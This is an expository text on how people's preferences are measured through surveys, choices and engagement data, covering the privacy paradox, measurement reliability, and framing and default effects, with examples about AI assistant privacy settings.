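Some surveys do much better, partly because researchers selected or designed the questions with actual choices in mind. *Global Evidence on Economic Preferences* (Falk, Becker and colleagues, 2018) introduced the Global Preference Survey, which covers 80,000 people in 76 countries. It measures patience, altruism, trust, and willingness to take risks, return favours and punish unfairness.

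The researchers first ran a study in Germany in which participants made choices for real money and answered many candidate questions. They kept the 12 questions that best predicted the paid choices and used the same data to weight them. For patience, a series of hypothetical choices between money today and more money later has a weight of 0.712, and a self-rating of willingness to wait has a weight of 0.288. For risk, the self-rating has slightly more weight than the hypothetical lotteries, so concrete questions do not always predict better than general ones.

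Falk and colleagues then guarded against several of the errors that vary by country by using back-translation, testing the questions in 22 countries, and adjusting sums of money to local incomes. The results fit what people report about their lives. For example, more patient people are more likely to save, and more generous people are more likely to donate or volunteer. They found that these relationships were similar in almost all the countries surveyed.

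That is good evidence that the questions distinguish patient from impatient people within a country, but weaker evidence about differences between countries. If everyone in Japan rated their own patience one point lower because they compared themselves with patient neighbours, patient Japanese people would still save more than impatient ones, but Japan's average rating would be too low. The choices between sums of money are less prone to this problem than the self-ratings.

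Switzerland provided a rare chance to compare hypothetical choices with real ones outside a laboratory. Until 2003, some municipalities let citizens vote by secret ballot on whether individual immigrants should become Swiss. Voters received a leaflet describing each applicant's age, sex, education, origin, language skills and integration. For *Validating vignette and conjoint survey experiments against real-world behavior*, Hainmueller, Hangartner and Yamamoto (2015) asked 1,979 citizens of the same municipalities to judge invented applicants described in the same terms. Each respondent completed ten rounds, using one of five survey designs.

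The subject seemed likely to produce dishonest answers because few people like to admit to discrimination. In the real votes, citizens rejected applicants from Turkey and the former Yugoslavia 15 to 19 percentage points more often than otherwise similar applicants from the Netherlands. The survey also took place more than ten years after the last vote. Still, the best design, which showed two applicants side by side in a table, came within 2 percentage points of the real effects on average. Other designs did less well, although some of the differences between the designs looked minor.

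The respondents had advantages over people answering questions about AI. They saw the same information as the voters, and the main analysis included only people who said they had voted in such referendums. Someone who has never used an AI assistant has no comparable experience.

The Swiss test also measured how much each characteristic changed an applicant's chances, not whether the survey predicted the overall rejection rate. Its result is consistent with Schmidt and Bijmolt's finding that choices between products exaggerate what people will pay, because a survey can get the relative importance of features right and still get the total wrong. For an AI company, such a survey might show whether users care more about deleting their records or about a lower price, but not how many would pay for a product that offered either.

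## How preferences are inferred from choices and where the inference fails

A company could put a private AI assistant on sale and count the buyers to learn how many people would pay for one. But it would have to make several assumptions to infer people's preferences from that count.

### From a purchase to a ranking

Suppose the company sells two monthly plans. The standard plan costs $8, and the company keeps users' conversations. The private plan costs $12, and the company deletes them. A teacher with $20 a month to spare buys the private plan.

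In the method described in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Preferences*, an economist uses prices and the teacher's budget to work out what she could have bought, then infers that she ranks the option she picked at least as high as all the others. The teacher could have taken the standard plan and kept $12, but she took the private plan and kept $8. Deletion is therefore worth at least $4 a month to her, provided she knew about both plans, understood the difference and was free to take either. With a budget of $10, she could have afforded only the standard plan, and an economist could have inferred nothing from that purchase about how she values privacy.

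The weak axiom of revealed preference also requires the teacher not to switch to the standard plan while she can still afford the private one. A stronger version covers chains of choices. If she picks the private plan over the standard one, and the standard one over a free plan with advertising, she must not pick the free plan when she could have the private one. Researchers rely on the stronger version because they can never watch a person choose from every possible set of options.

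People often break these rules. If the teacher buys the private plan in March and the standard one in April, she may have changed her mind, she may be indifferent, or she may be unable to weigh money against privacy. The encyclopedia describes how to distinguish the last two cases by adding a small bonus to one option, such as a dollar off. If she is indifferent, she should then choose the discounted plan. If she still switches between them, she probably cannot compare the plans.

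### Why economists trust choices

The teacher's purchase is better evidence than a survey answer in some ways. It cost her $4, so she had a reason to think about it. It is also harder to fake, because anyone can tick a box saying they value privacy, but keeping up the pretence through purchases would cost $4 a month.

Choices can also reveal preferences that people cannot put into words. A user may find one assistant slightly condescending without being able to say which phrases annoy her. A questionnaire would miss her reaction unless its author had thought to ask about it, but she might still switch to another assistant.

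*How are Preferences Revealed?* (Beshears, Choi and colleagues, 2008) notes that economists have traditionally dismissed self-reports as "cheap talk", and gives an example that seems to support this view. At one company, two-thirds of the employees surveyed said they were saving too little for retirement. A third of this group said they planned to save more within two months, but almost none did, so a forecast of the company's pension contributions would have been more accurate if it had ignored the survey.

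Beshears and colleagues argue that self-reports still contain information about people's goals, and that behaviour can also be a way of impressing others. Seventy percent of American smokers said they wanted to quit, and 41 percent had tried to quit in the previous year and failed after stopping for at least a day. Many of them had thus made an effort to act on what they said, even though their usual behaviour contradicted it.

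### The randomness problem

People in the same position do not all choose alike, so analysts usually work with probabilities. They assume that each option has a value to the person plus a random part, and that she picks the option with the higher total. The random part stands for everything the analyst cannot observe, including moods, misreadings and personal tastes. Under a common assumption about how it varies, the probability of choosing A over B follows the logit model:

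P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(uA − uB) / s))

Here uA and uB are the values of the two options, exp is the exponential function, and s measures the randomness in people's choices. If the values are equal, the probability is 50 percent. A larger difference in value moves it towards 0 or 100 percent, while a larger s moves it back towards 50.

Suppose that people in three countries value privacy equally, at 1 unit, and that the alternative is worth 0.

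| | Value of privacy | Cost of choosing it | Randomness (s) | Share choosing privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Country B | 1 | 2 | 1 | 27% |
| Country C | 1 | 0 | 3 | 58% |

An analyst who saw only the last column would conclude that people in A care most about privacy and people in B care least. She could correct the mistake about B by checking prices and counting how many menus people must click through. The mistake about C is harder to detect, because people who valued privacy only a third as much but chose as consistently as those in A would also produce 58 percent. Hess and Rose, in *Can scale and coefficient heterogeneity be separated in random coefficients models?*, explain that analysts cannot use such data to estimate values and randomness separately, only the two combined.

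Choices in C could be more random because the translation is confusing or people use the assistant on small screens. They could also be more random because people in C disagree more with each other, which is a real difference in values but not in the average value.

Choices can be partly random even when a task has a correct answer. *How Indecisiveness in Choice Behaviour affects the Magnitude of Parameter Estimates* reports two experiments in which one person repeatedly tried to click on the redder of two coloured boxes. The person was wrong 9 percent of the time in the first experiment and half the time in the second, which used colours that were harder to tell apart. In the second experiment, the person also chose one box about 60 percent of the time, although each was redder equally often. The paper suggests a dominant left eye and the slight ease of moving a mouse to the left as explanations.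 An analyst who did not know which box was redder might have inferred a preference from these choices.

In *Public preferences regarding data linkage for research*, Tully, Bernsten and colleagues (2020) encountered the randomness problem when they compared 1,004 people in Scotland with 974 in Sweden. Each participant made six hypothetical choices between two ways of linking people's records for research, and could reject both. The options differed in who did the research, which records they linked, what the research was for, who got any profits and who oversaw the work.

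At first, the Scots seemed to have stronger preferences about almost everything except oversight. For example, linking only health records, rather than adding data from sources such as online shopping accounts, had a weight of 0.92 in Scotland and 0.71 in Sweden. But when the analysis allowed one country to choose more consistently than the other, the Scots appeared to be more consistent, and only the difference about oversight remained statistically significant. Swedes gave more weight to having someone other than the researchers oversee the work.

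To separate how consistently people chose from what they valued, Tully and colleagues had to assume that the purpose of the research mattered equally in both countries. They chose purpose because it had differed little between the countries in their first analysis, but they could not prove the assumption from the choices alone. The comparison also leaves out people who said at the start that they would never accept data linkage, about a third of those who began the survey in each country.

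Researchers therefore need to test whether raw choice data from two countries are comparable, just as they do with survey scales. One approach is to compare ratios of weights, because randomness affects every weight in the same proportion. Suppose deletion has a weight of 1 and each extra dollar a weight of −0.25, so deletion is worth $4. If s triples, the estimated weights fall to about 0.33 and −0.083, but their ratio is still $4. But $4 is a much larger sacrifice in some countries than in others.

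Another approach is to test whether all the weights in one country are the same multiple of those in the other. If they are, a difference in randomness could explain the whole gap. *Incorporating end-users’ voices into the development of an implant for HIV prevention* reports such a test on choices made in South Africa and Zimbabwe. Preferences differed between the countries, so the study could not test for differences in randomness and analysed each country separately.

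Response times may also help researchers infer preferences, since people tend to decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time Will Tell*, prove that if response times meet a certain condition, researchers can infer preferences without assuming how the randomness in people's choices is distributed. Researchers comparing countries, however, would have to check that slow internet connections were not lengthening response times in one of them.

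### When people choose against their own interests

A choice can be a poor guide to what is good for the person who made it, even when it is measured perfectly. *Debiasing or regularisation?* states that before behavioural economics became prominent in the 1980s, economists generally assumed that preferences were consistent, independent of irrelevant features of the situation and revealed in choice. Beshears and colleagues distinguish revealed preferences from "normative preferences", which represent a person's actual interests, and describe five conditions under which the two are likely to differ.

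The first is passive choice, in which people accept a default. At four companies, 25 to 43 percent of employees were in the retirement plan six months after being hired if they had to sign up, compared with 86 to 96 percent if the company enrolled them automatically.

Complexity also discourages people from choosing. For every ten extra investment funds that a retirement plan offered, participation was 1.5 to 2 percentage points lower. An assistant with thirty privacy switches might therefore collect more data than one with three, even if their users cared equally about privacy.

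Inexperienced people make mistakes that they later learn to avoid. New credit card holders paid four times as much in fees as experienced ones, and paying a fee made them a third less likely to pay it again the next month. Beshears and colleagues therefore give more weight to the choices of experienced people. Experience may teach people less about privacy, because someone whose personal data has leaked may never find out which company was responsible.

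Marketing can persuade people to pay more for nearly the same thing. Some funds that track the S&P 500 charge about ten times as much as others, and differences in service do not explain the gap.

The last condition is a delay between a choice and its consequences. Suppose that reviewing her privacy settings would take a user 4 units of effort and bring her 6 units of benefit a month later, and that she gives half weight to anything that is not immediate. If she considers doing it next week, both the effort and the benefit are in the future, so the plan is worth −2 + 3 = 1, and she decides to go ahead. When next week comes, the effort counts in full, so the task is worth −4 + 3 = −1 and she puts it off again. Her plan and her behaviour reveal opposite preferences, and we cannot tell from the calculation which one to respect.

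All five conditions can vary between countries. Where AI assistants have only recently become available, for example, more users will be inexperienced. *Behavioral Welfare Economics* adds that laws may shape people's preferences, so people might value privacy more in one country than in another partly because the first country's laws have long protected it.

### Few alternatives and little money

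When a person has only one option, taking it reveals nothing about their preferences. If only one assistant works well in Amharic, we can infer little from its popularity among Amharic speakers about whether they accept its privacy policy. People may also stop wanting things they have never been able to get.

Low income restricts choice in a similar way. The extra $4 for the private plan is 0.1 percent of a monthly income of $4,000 but 2 percent of an income of $200. People in the poorer country may value privacy just as much but buy the private plan less often because they need the money for food.

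Economists face the same difficulty when they use wages to estimate how much people value their own safety. Suppose a job that adds a 1 in 10,000 risk of death each year pays $1,000 a year more than a safer job. If 10,000 workers accept it, they receive an extra $10 million in total and one of them is expected to die, so economists would say these workers value a "statistical life" at $10 million. If workers in a poorer country accept the same risk for $50, the figure is $500,000. But $50 may matter as much to them as $1,000 does to the richer workers, so the lower figure doesn't show that they care only a twentieth as much about staying alive.

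*Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) points out further problems with this method, even within one country. Dangerous jobs differ from safe ones in ways that researchers cannot observe, so the extra pay may partly compensate for something else, such as night shifts. The people who take these jobs may also be unusually willing to accept risk. Finally, the method assumes that workers can judge small changes in the risk of death, which people do badly.

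One paper concludes that methods based on choices are not automatically better than those based on statements. In its survey, about 3,000 Americans chose between pairs of written life stories that varied in income, age at death and other features. Nobody had to judge a small probability, but the choices were hypothetical.

### What people click on and what they want to see

Social media companies infer preferences from what users click on, reply to or watch, and show them more of what they are likely to engage with. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, compare this to a party host who sees a guest finish a bowl of crisps and refills it, though the guest may have been hoping the host would take the bowl away.

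Their model gives each user an impulsive self and a reflective self. After each post, there is a probability *q* that the reflective self still wants to continue. While it does, each post is worth *v* on average, but costs *W*, the value of whatever else she could be doing. There is also a probability *p* that a post appeals to the impulsive self, in which case she moves on to the next one automatically, whether or not the reflective self has had enough. Her average session therefore has a part she wants and a part she does not:

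Posts per session = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Net value to her = (*v* − *W*)/(1 − *q*) − *pW*/(1 − *p*)

For example, when *v* = 2 and *W* = 1, two quite different changes to her feed have the same effect on how long her sessions last.

| Feed | *q* | *p* | Posts per session | Net value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4/5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| More interesting | 8/9 | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| More compulsive | 4/5 | 4/5 | 9 | 1 |

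The company sees sessions grow from five posts to nine in both cases, and cannot tell from their length whether she is much better or much worse off. If it keeps making the feed more compulsive, her sessions will lengthen to ten posts. Beyond that point, visiting leaves her worse off than staying away, and she quits. A company that judged its AI assistant by conversation length could make the same mistake.

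Kleinberg and colleagues assume that the company only wants to make its users happy, so the error comes entirely from treating time spent as a measure of satisfaction. They also point out that compulsive content is not always bad, because the reflective self may enjoy it more too. Their model treats the reflective self's preferences as the person's real ones, which is an ethical assumption that someone who enjoys wasting an evening might reject.

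In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) tested whether Twitter (now X) users wanted to see the posts that the company selected for engagement. They recruited 806 American users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking would have shown each user, and the researchers separately collected the ten most recent posts from accounts that user followed. Participants then saw all the posts in random order and answered questions about each one, including whether they wanted to see posts like it.

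Overall, participants liked the engagement-based selection slightly better than the chronological one, by 0.06 standard deviations (researchers often call a difference of 0.2 small). But they liked its political posts less, by 0.18 standard deviations. Posts in the engagement-based selection also expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations) and more hostility towards political opponents (by 0.24). Twitter's experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based ranking, so time spent was a misleading guide to which political posts they wanted.

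The evidence is limited partly by its sample of crowdworkers, who were younger and more often Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey. Participants may also have been reluctant to admit that they enjoyed angry posts. The study measured their reactions at only one point in time, and the accounts they followed may have reflected years of Twitter's recommendations.

Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted, using the ten posts each participant rated highest out of about twenty. This feed was less angry and less partisan than the engagement-based one. However, almost all the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the participant's own side, while attacks on the other side remained about as common. Some participants might have welcomed polite posts from political opponents, but the roughly twenty posts available may have included few.

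## The privacy paradox as a test case

Researchers have been comparing what people say about privacy with what they do since at least 2001. Many first concluded that concern about privacy barely affects behaviour. Later studies found that it has a small effect, and that poor measurement can explain some of the apparent gap between concern and behaviour.

### How researchers found the gap

*Privacy attitudes and privacy behaviour* (2015), a review of this research, traces the term "privacy paradox" to a 2001 report by Brown and a 2007 article by Patricia Norberg, Daniel Horne and David Horne. The 2007 article reports that people disclosed more personal information than they had intended to. Norberg and Horne (2007), in *Privacy attitudes and privacy-related behavior*, likewise describe people who dislike giving out a piece of information and then give it out anyway for no apparent benefit.

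*The Privacy Paradox Is a Misnomer* (Cofone, 2026) recounts several other early experiments. In online shopping simulations, people who had expressed high concern about privacy disclosed as much as people who had expressed little. In another experiment, nearly 90 percent of participants said they were highly concerned, yet almost 90 percent agreed to give their full name and address for a loyalty card. In a third, participants chose between two identical shops, one of which asked for more sensitive information. They tended to buy from the cheaper shop even when it asked for more, and showed no preference when prices were equal. The equal-price result is the hardest to reconcile with real concern, because these shoppers could have protected their privacy at no extra cost.

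*The Digital Privacy Paradox and Choice Architecture* (Athey, Catalini and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2017) reports an experiment built into the launch of a digital wallet for thousands of students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Small incentives sharply reduced the share of students who protected their friends' privacy. The researchers also randomized the order of the wallets on offer, which affected the wallet students adopted, often against their stated privacy preferences. Reassuring but irrelevant information also made students more willing to give up data.

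These choices had real consequences, but when a student gives up a friend's privacy, the loss falls mainly on the friend. The incentive result may reflect what students think they owe their friends more than how much they value their own privacy.

### Why concerned people disclose

One explanation is that people weigh the drawbacks of disclosing against the benefits, which researchers call the privacy calculus. Suppose a user rates the drawback of handing over her phone number at 3 and the benefit of opening an account at 5. She discloses the number even though she is concerned about her privacy. On this view, people should disclose less when the benefit shrinks or their concern grows. *Disentangling the Paradox of the Privacy Paradox on Social Media* (Wang, Dienlin and Metzger, 2026) reports that, in an earlier study of Facebook, the benefits people saw in disclosing predicted what they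 disclosed better than their concerns did.

The privacy calculus fits the effect of incentives at MIT, but it does not explain why irrelevant information or the order of a list matters. It also cannot be refuted if researchers infer the size of the benefit from the disclosure itself.

Another explanation is present bias, the tendency to give extra weight to immediate drawbacks and benefits, which can make a user keep putting off a review of her privacy settings. People who know they have this bias should be willing to pay to restrict their future choices, just as some gamblers leave their credit cards at home.

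Cofone argues that people who don't know how risky a disclosure is can look equally impatient without being tempted. Suppose a firm offers someone $100 now or $150 in a year. She thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the firm is sound and will certainly pay, and a 50 percent chance that it is shaky and has an 80 percent chance of collapsing each year. The later payment has an expected value of 150 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2) = $90, so she takes the $100.

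Now suppose the firm offers her $100 in one year or $150 in two. These payments are worth 100 × 0.6 = $60 and 150 × (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.04) = $78, so she prefers to wait. She appears impatient only when money is available immediately, like a present-biased person. But if the firm survives the first year, she will stick to her plan to wait, because the firm is probably sound.

Similarly, someone who cannot tell how risky an AI assistant is may reasonably start using it and want to reconsider when she knows more. She should therefore be willing to pay to keep the option of changing her mind, whereas a present-biased person who knows about her bias should be willing to pay to remove that option.

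Cofone tested these predictions on 357 Americans. Each could have a $5 Starbucks voucher, or a $7 voucher if they let a promotional website publish their name and favourite drink. They could choose immediately or wait a week for more information about the website. All the vouchers arrived at the same time, regardless of when people chose. Waiting reduced the value of either voucher by $1 for one group, while choosing immediately did so for another.

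| Group | Chose privacy immediately | Chose disclosure immediately | Waited |
|---|---|---|---|
| No charge (119 people) | 25% | 53% | 22% |
| Waiting costs $1 (118 people) | 20% | 65% | 14% |
| Choosing immediately costs $1 (120 people) | 10% | 29% | 61% |

The share who waited fell by 7 percentage points when waiting cost $1, while the share who locked in privacy fell by 15 points when choosing immediately cost $1. Cofone concludes that people valued flexibility more than commitment, and that uncertainty drives their behaviour more than temptation does.

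The evidence for this is weak. Fourteen percent paid to wait and 10 percent paid to lock in privacy, a difference that could easily arise by chance in groups of this size. In the last group, 29 percent chose to disclose immediately for $6, although they could have had $7 by waiting. Neither theory predicts this, and these people probably just wanted to be finished. Present-biased people who are unaware of their bias would not pay to bind themselves either, so low demand for commitment does not rule out present bias. The information was also trivial, and people may decide differently about medical records.

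Evidence is mixed on whether telling people more about the consequences of disclosure narrows the gap, as it should if they disclose out of ignorance. Athey and colleagues found that MIT students given more information about privacy trade-offs were just as likely to act against their stated preferences. But Cofone also cites research in which shoppers paid more to buy from retailers that protected their privacy once the retailers' policies were easy to see. Information may help mainly when it makes the options easy to compare. Even with perfect notices, people would still be uncertain what a company will do with their data in ten years.

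People may also give up on protecting their privacy because they think it is futile. If such resignation explains the paradox, concern should affect behaviour least among the most resigned. Wang and colleagues cite one study that found this pattern, but in their own survey of 1,398 American social media users, the link between concern and behaviour was slightly stronger among people who scored high on privacy cynicism.

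But their questions may not have captured resignation. They asked, for example, whether respondents were motivated to protect their private information. People who scored high on cynicism were more confident that they could protect it, so some of them may have been content rather than resigned.

The legal scholar Daniel Solove argued in 2021 that there is no privacy paradox. According to Cofone's summary, Solove thinks researchers have confused people's general attitudes with their decisions in particular situations. Someone can, without contradiction, care a great deal about privacy and still give a pharmacist her date of birth. If Solove is right, people's attitudes to a particular disclosure should predict that disclosure much better than their general concern about privacy does.

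*Breaking the Privacy Paradox* similarly argues that people may not lose their privacy when they disclose information. A patient who tells her doctor about an illness keeps her privacy if the clinic uses the information only to treat her, but loses it if the clinic sells the information to an insurer. She can therefore disclose freely and object strongly to the sale without contradicting herself.

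Solove's argument explains the loyalty card better than it explains the people Norberg and Horne describe, who gave out the same information they had objected to giving. Even then, the situation may have differed, since a person may dislike telling companies in general her income but trust the particular researcher who asks for it.

### Concern has a small effect

In a 2017 meta-analysis, Baruh and colleagues pooled 37 studies of privacy concern and information sharing and found a correlation of −0.13, meaning that more concerned people shared slightly less. Concern was unrelated to overall social media use, but it was related to specific behaviours, such as sharing information and taking protective measures.

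The median study in the meta-analysis had about 300 participants, enough to detect a correlation as small as −0.13 only about 60 percent of the time. In the other 40 percent of cases, researchers would find no significant relationship and might report a paradox. They would need about 760 participants to detect the correlation 95 percent of the time.

Wang and colleagues found no paradox in their early 2023 survey. They asked respondents separately how concerned they were about privacy from other people, such as a boss or a former partner, and from institutions, such as advertisers and governments. They also asked how often respondents took protective measures, such as limiting who could see a post. After adjusting for age, gender, education and income, people whose concern was one standard deviation above average took protective measures more often than average. The difference was 0.22 standard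 deviations for measures against other people and 0.24 for measures against institutions.

All the behaviour was self-reported, so people who had just expressed concern may have exaggerated their precautions to appear consistent. Response styles, such as choosing high numbers on every scale, could also produce a positive correlation even if concern had no effect. Records of respondents' privacy settings would have been better evidence. The sample came from a commercial panel of volunteers in one country, so it cannot show how concern and behaviour are related elsewhere.

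The survey and the meta-analysis also test a different claim from the one in the 2007 experiment. Suppose three people say they will disclose 2, 5 and 8 of 20 pieces of information, but disclose 10, 13 and 16. Intention and behaviour are perfectly correlated, yet each person discloses eight more pieces than intended. A positive correlation rules out the claim that concern is irrelevant to behaviour, but people can still disclose far more than they say they want to.

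Solove's prediction about specific attitudes has better support. Wang and colleagues cite a German study that questioned 1,403 people three times over a year. Participants' general concern about online privacy correlated at only −0.09 with how much they shared. Their answers about whether it was sensible to disclose each of ten pieces of information, such as their address, correlated at 0.66 with how often they disclosed those pieces. The questions about specific attitudes and about disclosure were nearly identical, which may have encouraged consistent answers, but the difference between the two correlations is very large.

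*Rethinking the Trade-Off*, a review of 119 studies from 2018 to 2023, compared studies that found a significant relationship between disclosure and its perceived costs with studies that did not. Of the studies that found no significant relationship, 66 percent had measured costs and disclosure on different dimensions of privacy, for example by asking about surveillance by companies and then measuring what people told their friends. Of the studies that found one, 32 percent had done this. Researchers who match their measures may also be more careful in other ways, so matching may not explain the whole difference.

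Wang and colleagues suggest that matching concerns and behaviours by audience helped them find a relationship, but their matched pairs were hardly more closely correlated than the mismatched ones. Concern about other people correlated at 0.21 with precautions against other people and at 0.22 with precautions against institutions. Concern about institutions correlated at 0.25 with precautions against institutions and at 0.21 with precautions against other people. Naming the audience may therefore matter less than naming the piece of information or the action.

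### How poor measurement creates a gap

Even when a question and a behaviour match, noisy measures can hide the relationship between them. Reliability is the share of the variation in a measure that reflects real differences between people rather than random error. If the errors in two measures are unrelated, then:

observed r = true r × √(reliability of x × reliability of y)

Suppose concern and disclosure have a true correlation of 0.5 (ignoring its sign), the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.6, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.5. Researchers will observe a correlation of about 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.27. Concern would really account for 25 percent of the variance in disclosure but appear to account for about 7.5 percent, even if everyone answered the questionnaire sincerely.

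A single choice is often an especially unreliable measure. Whether someone gives a shop her email address depends on whether she is in a hurry, whether a queue is behind her and how the cashier asks. Averaging several choices cancels out much of this noise. If one choice has a reliability of *r*, the average of *k* similar choices has a reliability of *kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*). With the same questionnaire, one choice with a reliability of 0.2 would reduce the true correlation of 0.5 to an observed correlation of 0.17. The average of ten such choices has a reliability of 0.71, which would raise the observed correlation to 0.33.

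Questionnaires can be unreliable too, even popular ones. Groß (2021), in *Validity and Reliability of the Scale Internet Users' Information Privacy Concerns (IUIPC)*, tested a scale that researchers often use to study the privacy paradox. Its ten questions cover people's control over their data, their awareness of how companies use it, and their dislike of companies collecting it. Groß checked whether the questions on each topic measured a single attitude and did so consistently, using three samples totaling 1,031 participants.

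The questions about collection were highly reliable (0.91). Those about control and awareness each had a reliability of only 0.66, below Groß's minimum of 0.70, and the full scale failed several tests of validity. Two questions performed especially badly, perhaps because each asked about two things at once. One asked whether respondents wanted to be both aware and knowledgeable about how companies would use their information. Removing both questions improved the scale's validity and reliability, and the improvement held in a separate sample.

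The eight-question version would not eliminate the privacy paradox, though. Its total scores correlated at 0.96 with those from the original, so both versions rank people almost identically. The short version also covers less of what people might mean by privacy concern.

Groß found another problem that the attenuation formula does not cover. The scale uses the word "privacy" four times, and some of its questions are hard to disagree with, such as whether companies should disclose how they use people's data. In one sample, the average score for awareness was 6.5 out of 7. Groß therefore warns researchers not to call a group especially privacy-sensitive just because its average is above the midpoint of 4. If leading questions make nearly everyone seem very concerned, ordinary behaviour will look hypocritical.

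Measurement error doesn't fully explain the weak link between concern and behaviour either. In the survey by Wang and colleagues, the measures of concern about institutions and precautions against them had reliabilities of 0.87 and 0.83. Correcting their correlation of 0.25 for this error would raise it only to about 0.29. Other influences on behaviour, such as habit, convenience and what friends do, must account for most of the differences between people.

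### Asking about an AI assistant's memory

These findings suggest how to interpret the hypothetical users who object to an AI assistant's memory but leave it on. The polling firm would have learned little about whether they would turn it off by asking how concerned they were about privacy. Psychologists recommend matching a question to a behaviour in action, target, context and time. A better question would be, "Would you turn off the assistant's memory on your own account this month, if you then had to explain your job again in every new conversation?" It specifies the action (turning off), the target (the memory), the context (the user's own account) and the time (this month). It also includes the inconvenience of turning the memory off, which the privacy calculus suggests people will consider.

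Studies of voice assistants illustrate why it matters which behaviour is measured. Wang and colleagues cite one in which concern about privacy was not significantly related to whether people intended to adopt one. In another, people who were more concerned about their smart speakers were more likely to turn them off during private conversations or delete recordings. Someone may buy a speaker to play music and express her concern in how she uses it. An AI company that counted only subscriptions would miss this, whereas records of deleted conversations and temporary chats might reveal it.

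However, a specific question is not always the right one. The more closely a question matches a behaviour, the better it predicts that behaviour, but the less it reveals about anything else. A user may say she is worried about privacy because she thinks companies should not keep anyone's conversations without permission. Her own settings are not a test of that opinion, because turning off memory in her account would not protect other people. A company that wants to know which rule the public would support has to ask people about the rule.

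Researchers should also check reliability before they interpret a gap. They could ask some respondents the same question again two weeks later, and record a setting over several months rather than on one day. In a cross-cultural study, they would need to do this in every country. Suppose that in countries A and B, privacy concern and behaviour have a true correlation of 0.5, and the measure of behaviour has a reliability of 0.5. If the questionnaire has a reliability of 0.8 in A but a confusing translation reduces it to 0.4 in B, the observed correlations will be 0.32 and 0.22. People in B will appear to act on their values less, although the only difference is the translation.

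If a gap remains after these checks, it may be because users don't know about the switch, value the time the memory saves, are procrastinating or feel resigned. The company could ask users which of these applies, and show them the switch, before deciding that they didn't mean what they told the pollster.

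## How framing and choice architecture change the result

A survey question about an AI assistant's memory has to be worded one way or another, and the memory setting has to start on or off. A framing effect is a change in people's answers or choices caused by describing the same options differently. Choice architecture is the way options are presented, including the default, the order, the effort each option takes and which options are offered. Framing and choice architecture can each shift a result by tens of percentage points. When comparing countries, though, the size of the shift matters less than whether it is the same in each country.

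### The disease problem

The psychologists Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, asked students at two North American universities to imagine that the United States was preparing for a disease expected to kill 600 people. One group of 152 students chose between two programmes:

- Program A would save 200 people.
- Program B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody.

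Seventy-two percent chose Program A. Another 155 students read the same story with the outcomes described as deaths. Under Program C, 400 people would die. Under Program D, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that all 600 would. Programs C and D have the same outcomes as A and B, but only 22 percent chose C.

Tversky and Kahneman explain the switch with prospect theory, in which people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, and each additional unit matters less than the one before. Suppose the felt value of an outcome is the square root of the number of lives. Saving 200 people for certain is then worth √200 = 14.1, while a one-third chance of saving 600 is worth √600 / 3 = 8.2, so the certain option looks better. When the same outcomes are losses, 400 certain deaths feel like −√400 = −20, and a two-thirds chance of 600 deaths feels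 like −2√600 / 3 = −16.3, so the gamble looks better. (The full theory also adjusts the probabilities.)

Other researchers doubt that the students were being inconsistent. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, note one argument that people make different assumptions about what the two versions leave unsaid. For example, "200 people will be saved" does not mention the other 400, so a reader might hope that some of them survive. If this is right, a pollster could reduce the effect by stating both halves of each outcome.

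Framing effects can persist when the stakes are real, so revealed preferences can depend on presentation too. In another problem, Tversky and Kahneman asked students to make two decisions at once. They could take a sure $240 or a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and they could accept a sure loss of $750 or a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent took the sure gain and the risky loss, which together give a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. Only 3 percent took the risky gain and the sure loss, which give the same chances of winning $250 or losing $750 and so are $10 better either way. When another group saw the two pairs added up, all 86 students picked the better one. A modified version with real payments produced a similar pattern.

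*Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk* (Ruggeri et al., 2020) repeated the money questions from the 1979 paper that introduced prospect theory, with 4,098 people in 19 countries. In the pooled data, 16 of the 17 questions gave the original result, though most effects were smaller than in 1979. The framing effect appeared in all 19 countries. The sample included no country in Africa or South Asia, and two-thirds of the participants had been to university.

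### Defaults and the wording of consent

In *Defaults, Framing and Privacy*, Johnson, Bellman and Lohse (2002) asked 277 members of an online panel whether they wanted to hear about more health surveys. Each person saw one of four tick boxes.

| Wording | Box at the start | If the person does nothing | Share who agreed to hear more |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Notify me" | Empty | No notifications | 48.2% |
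| "Notify me" | Ticked | Notifications | 73.8% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Ticked | No notifications | 69.2% |
| "Do NOT notify me" | Empty | Notifications | 96.3% |

The top row is the usual opt-in form and the bottom row is the usual opt-out form, where twice as many people agreed. The other two rows separate the effect of the default from that of the wording. Changing only the default raised agreement by 26 or 27 percentage points, and changing only the wording raised it by 21 to 23.

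A second experiment, with 235 people, replaced the tick box with "yes" and "no" buttons. Changing the default again shifted agreement by about 30 points, but the effect of the wording reversed. When neither button was selected in advance, 71 percent agreed to be notified if the form said "Do NOT notify me", compared with 88 percent if it said "Notify me". Some people may have been confused by the double negative of answering "no" to "Do NOT notify me", although Johnson and colleagues doubt that confusion explains all the differences. Because the effect of a phrase can change with the form, a researcher cannot measure it on one form and subtract it from the results of another.

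The version with no default does not necessarily show what people really want, because the participants already belonged to a survey panel and most were probably happy to hear about more surveys. Johnson and colleagues warn against assuming that the same would hold for privacy decisions.

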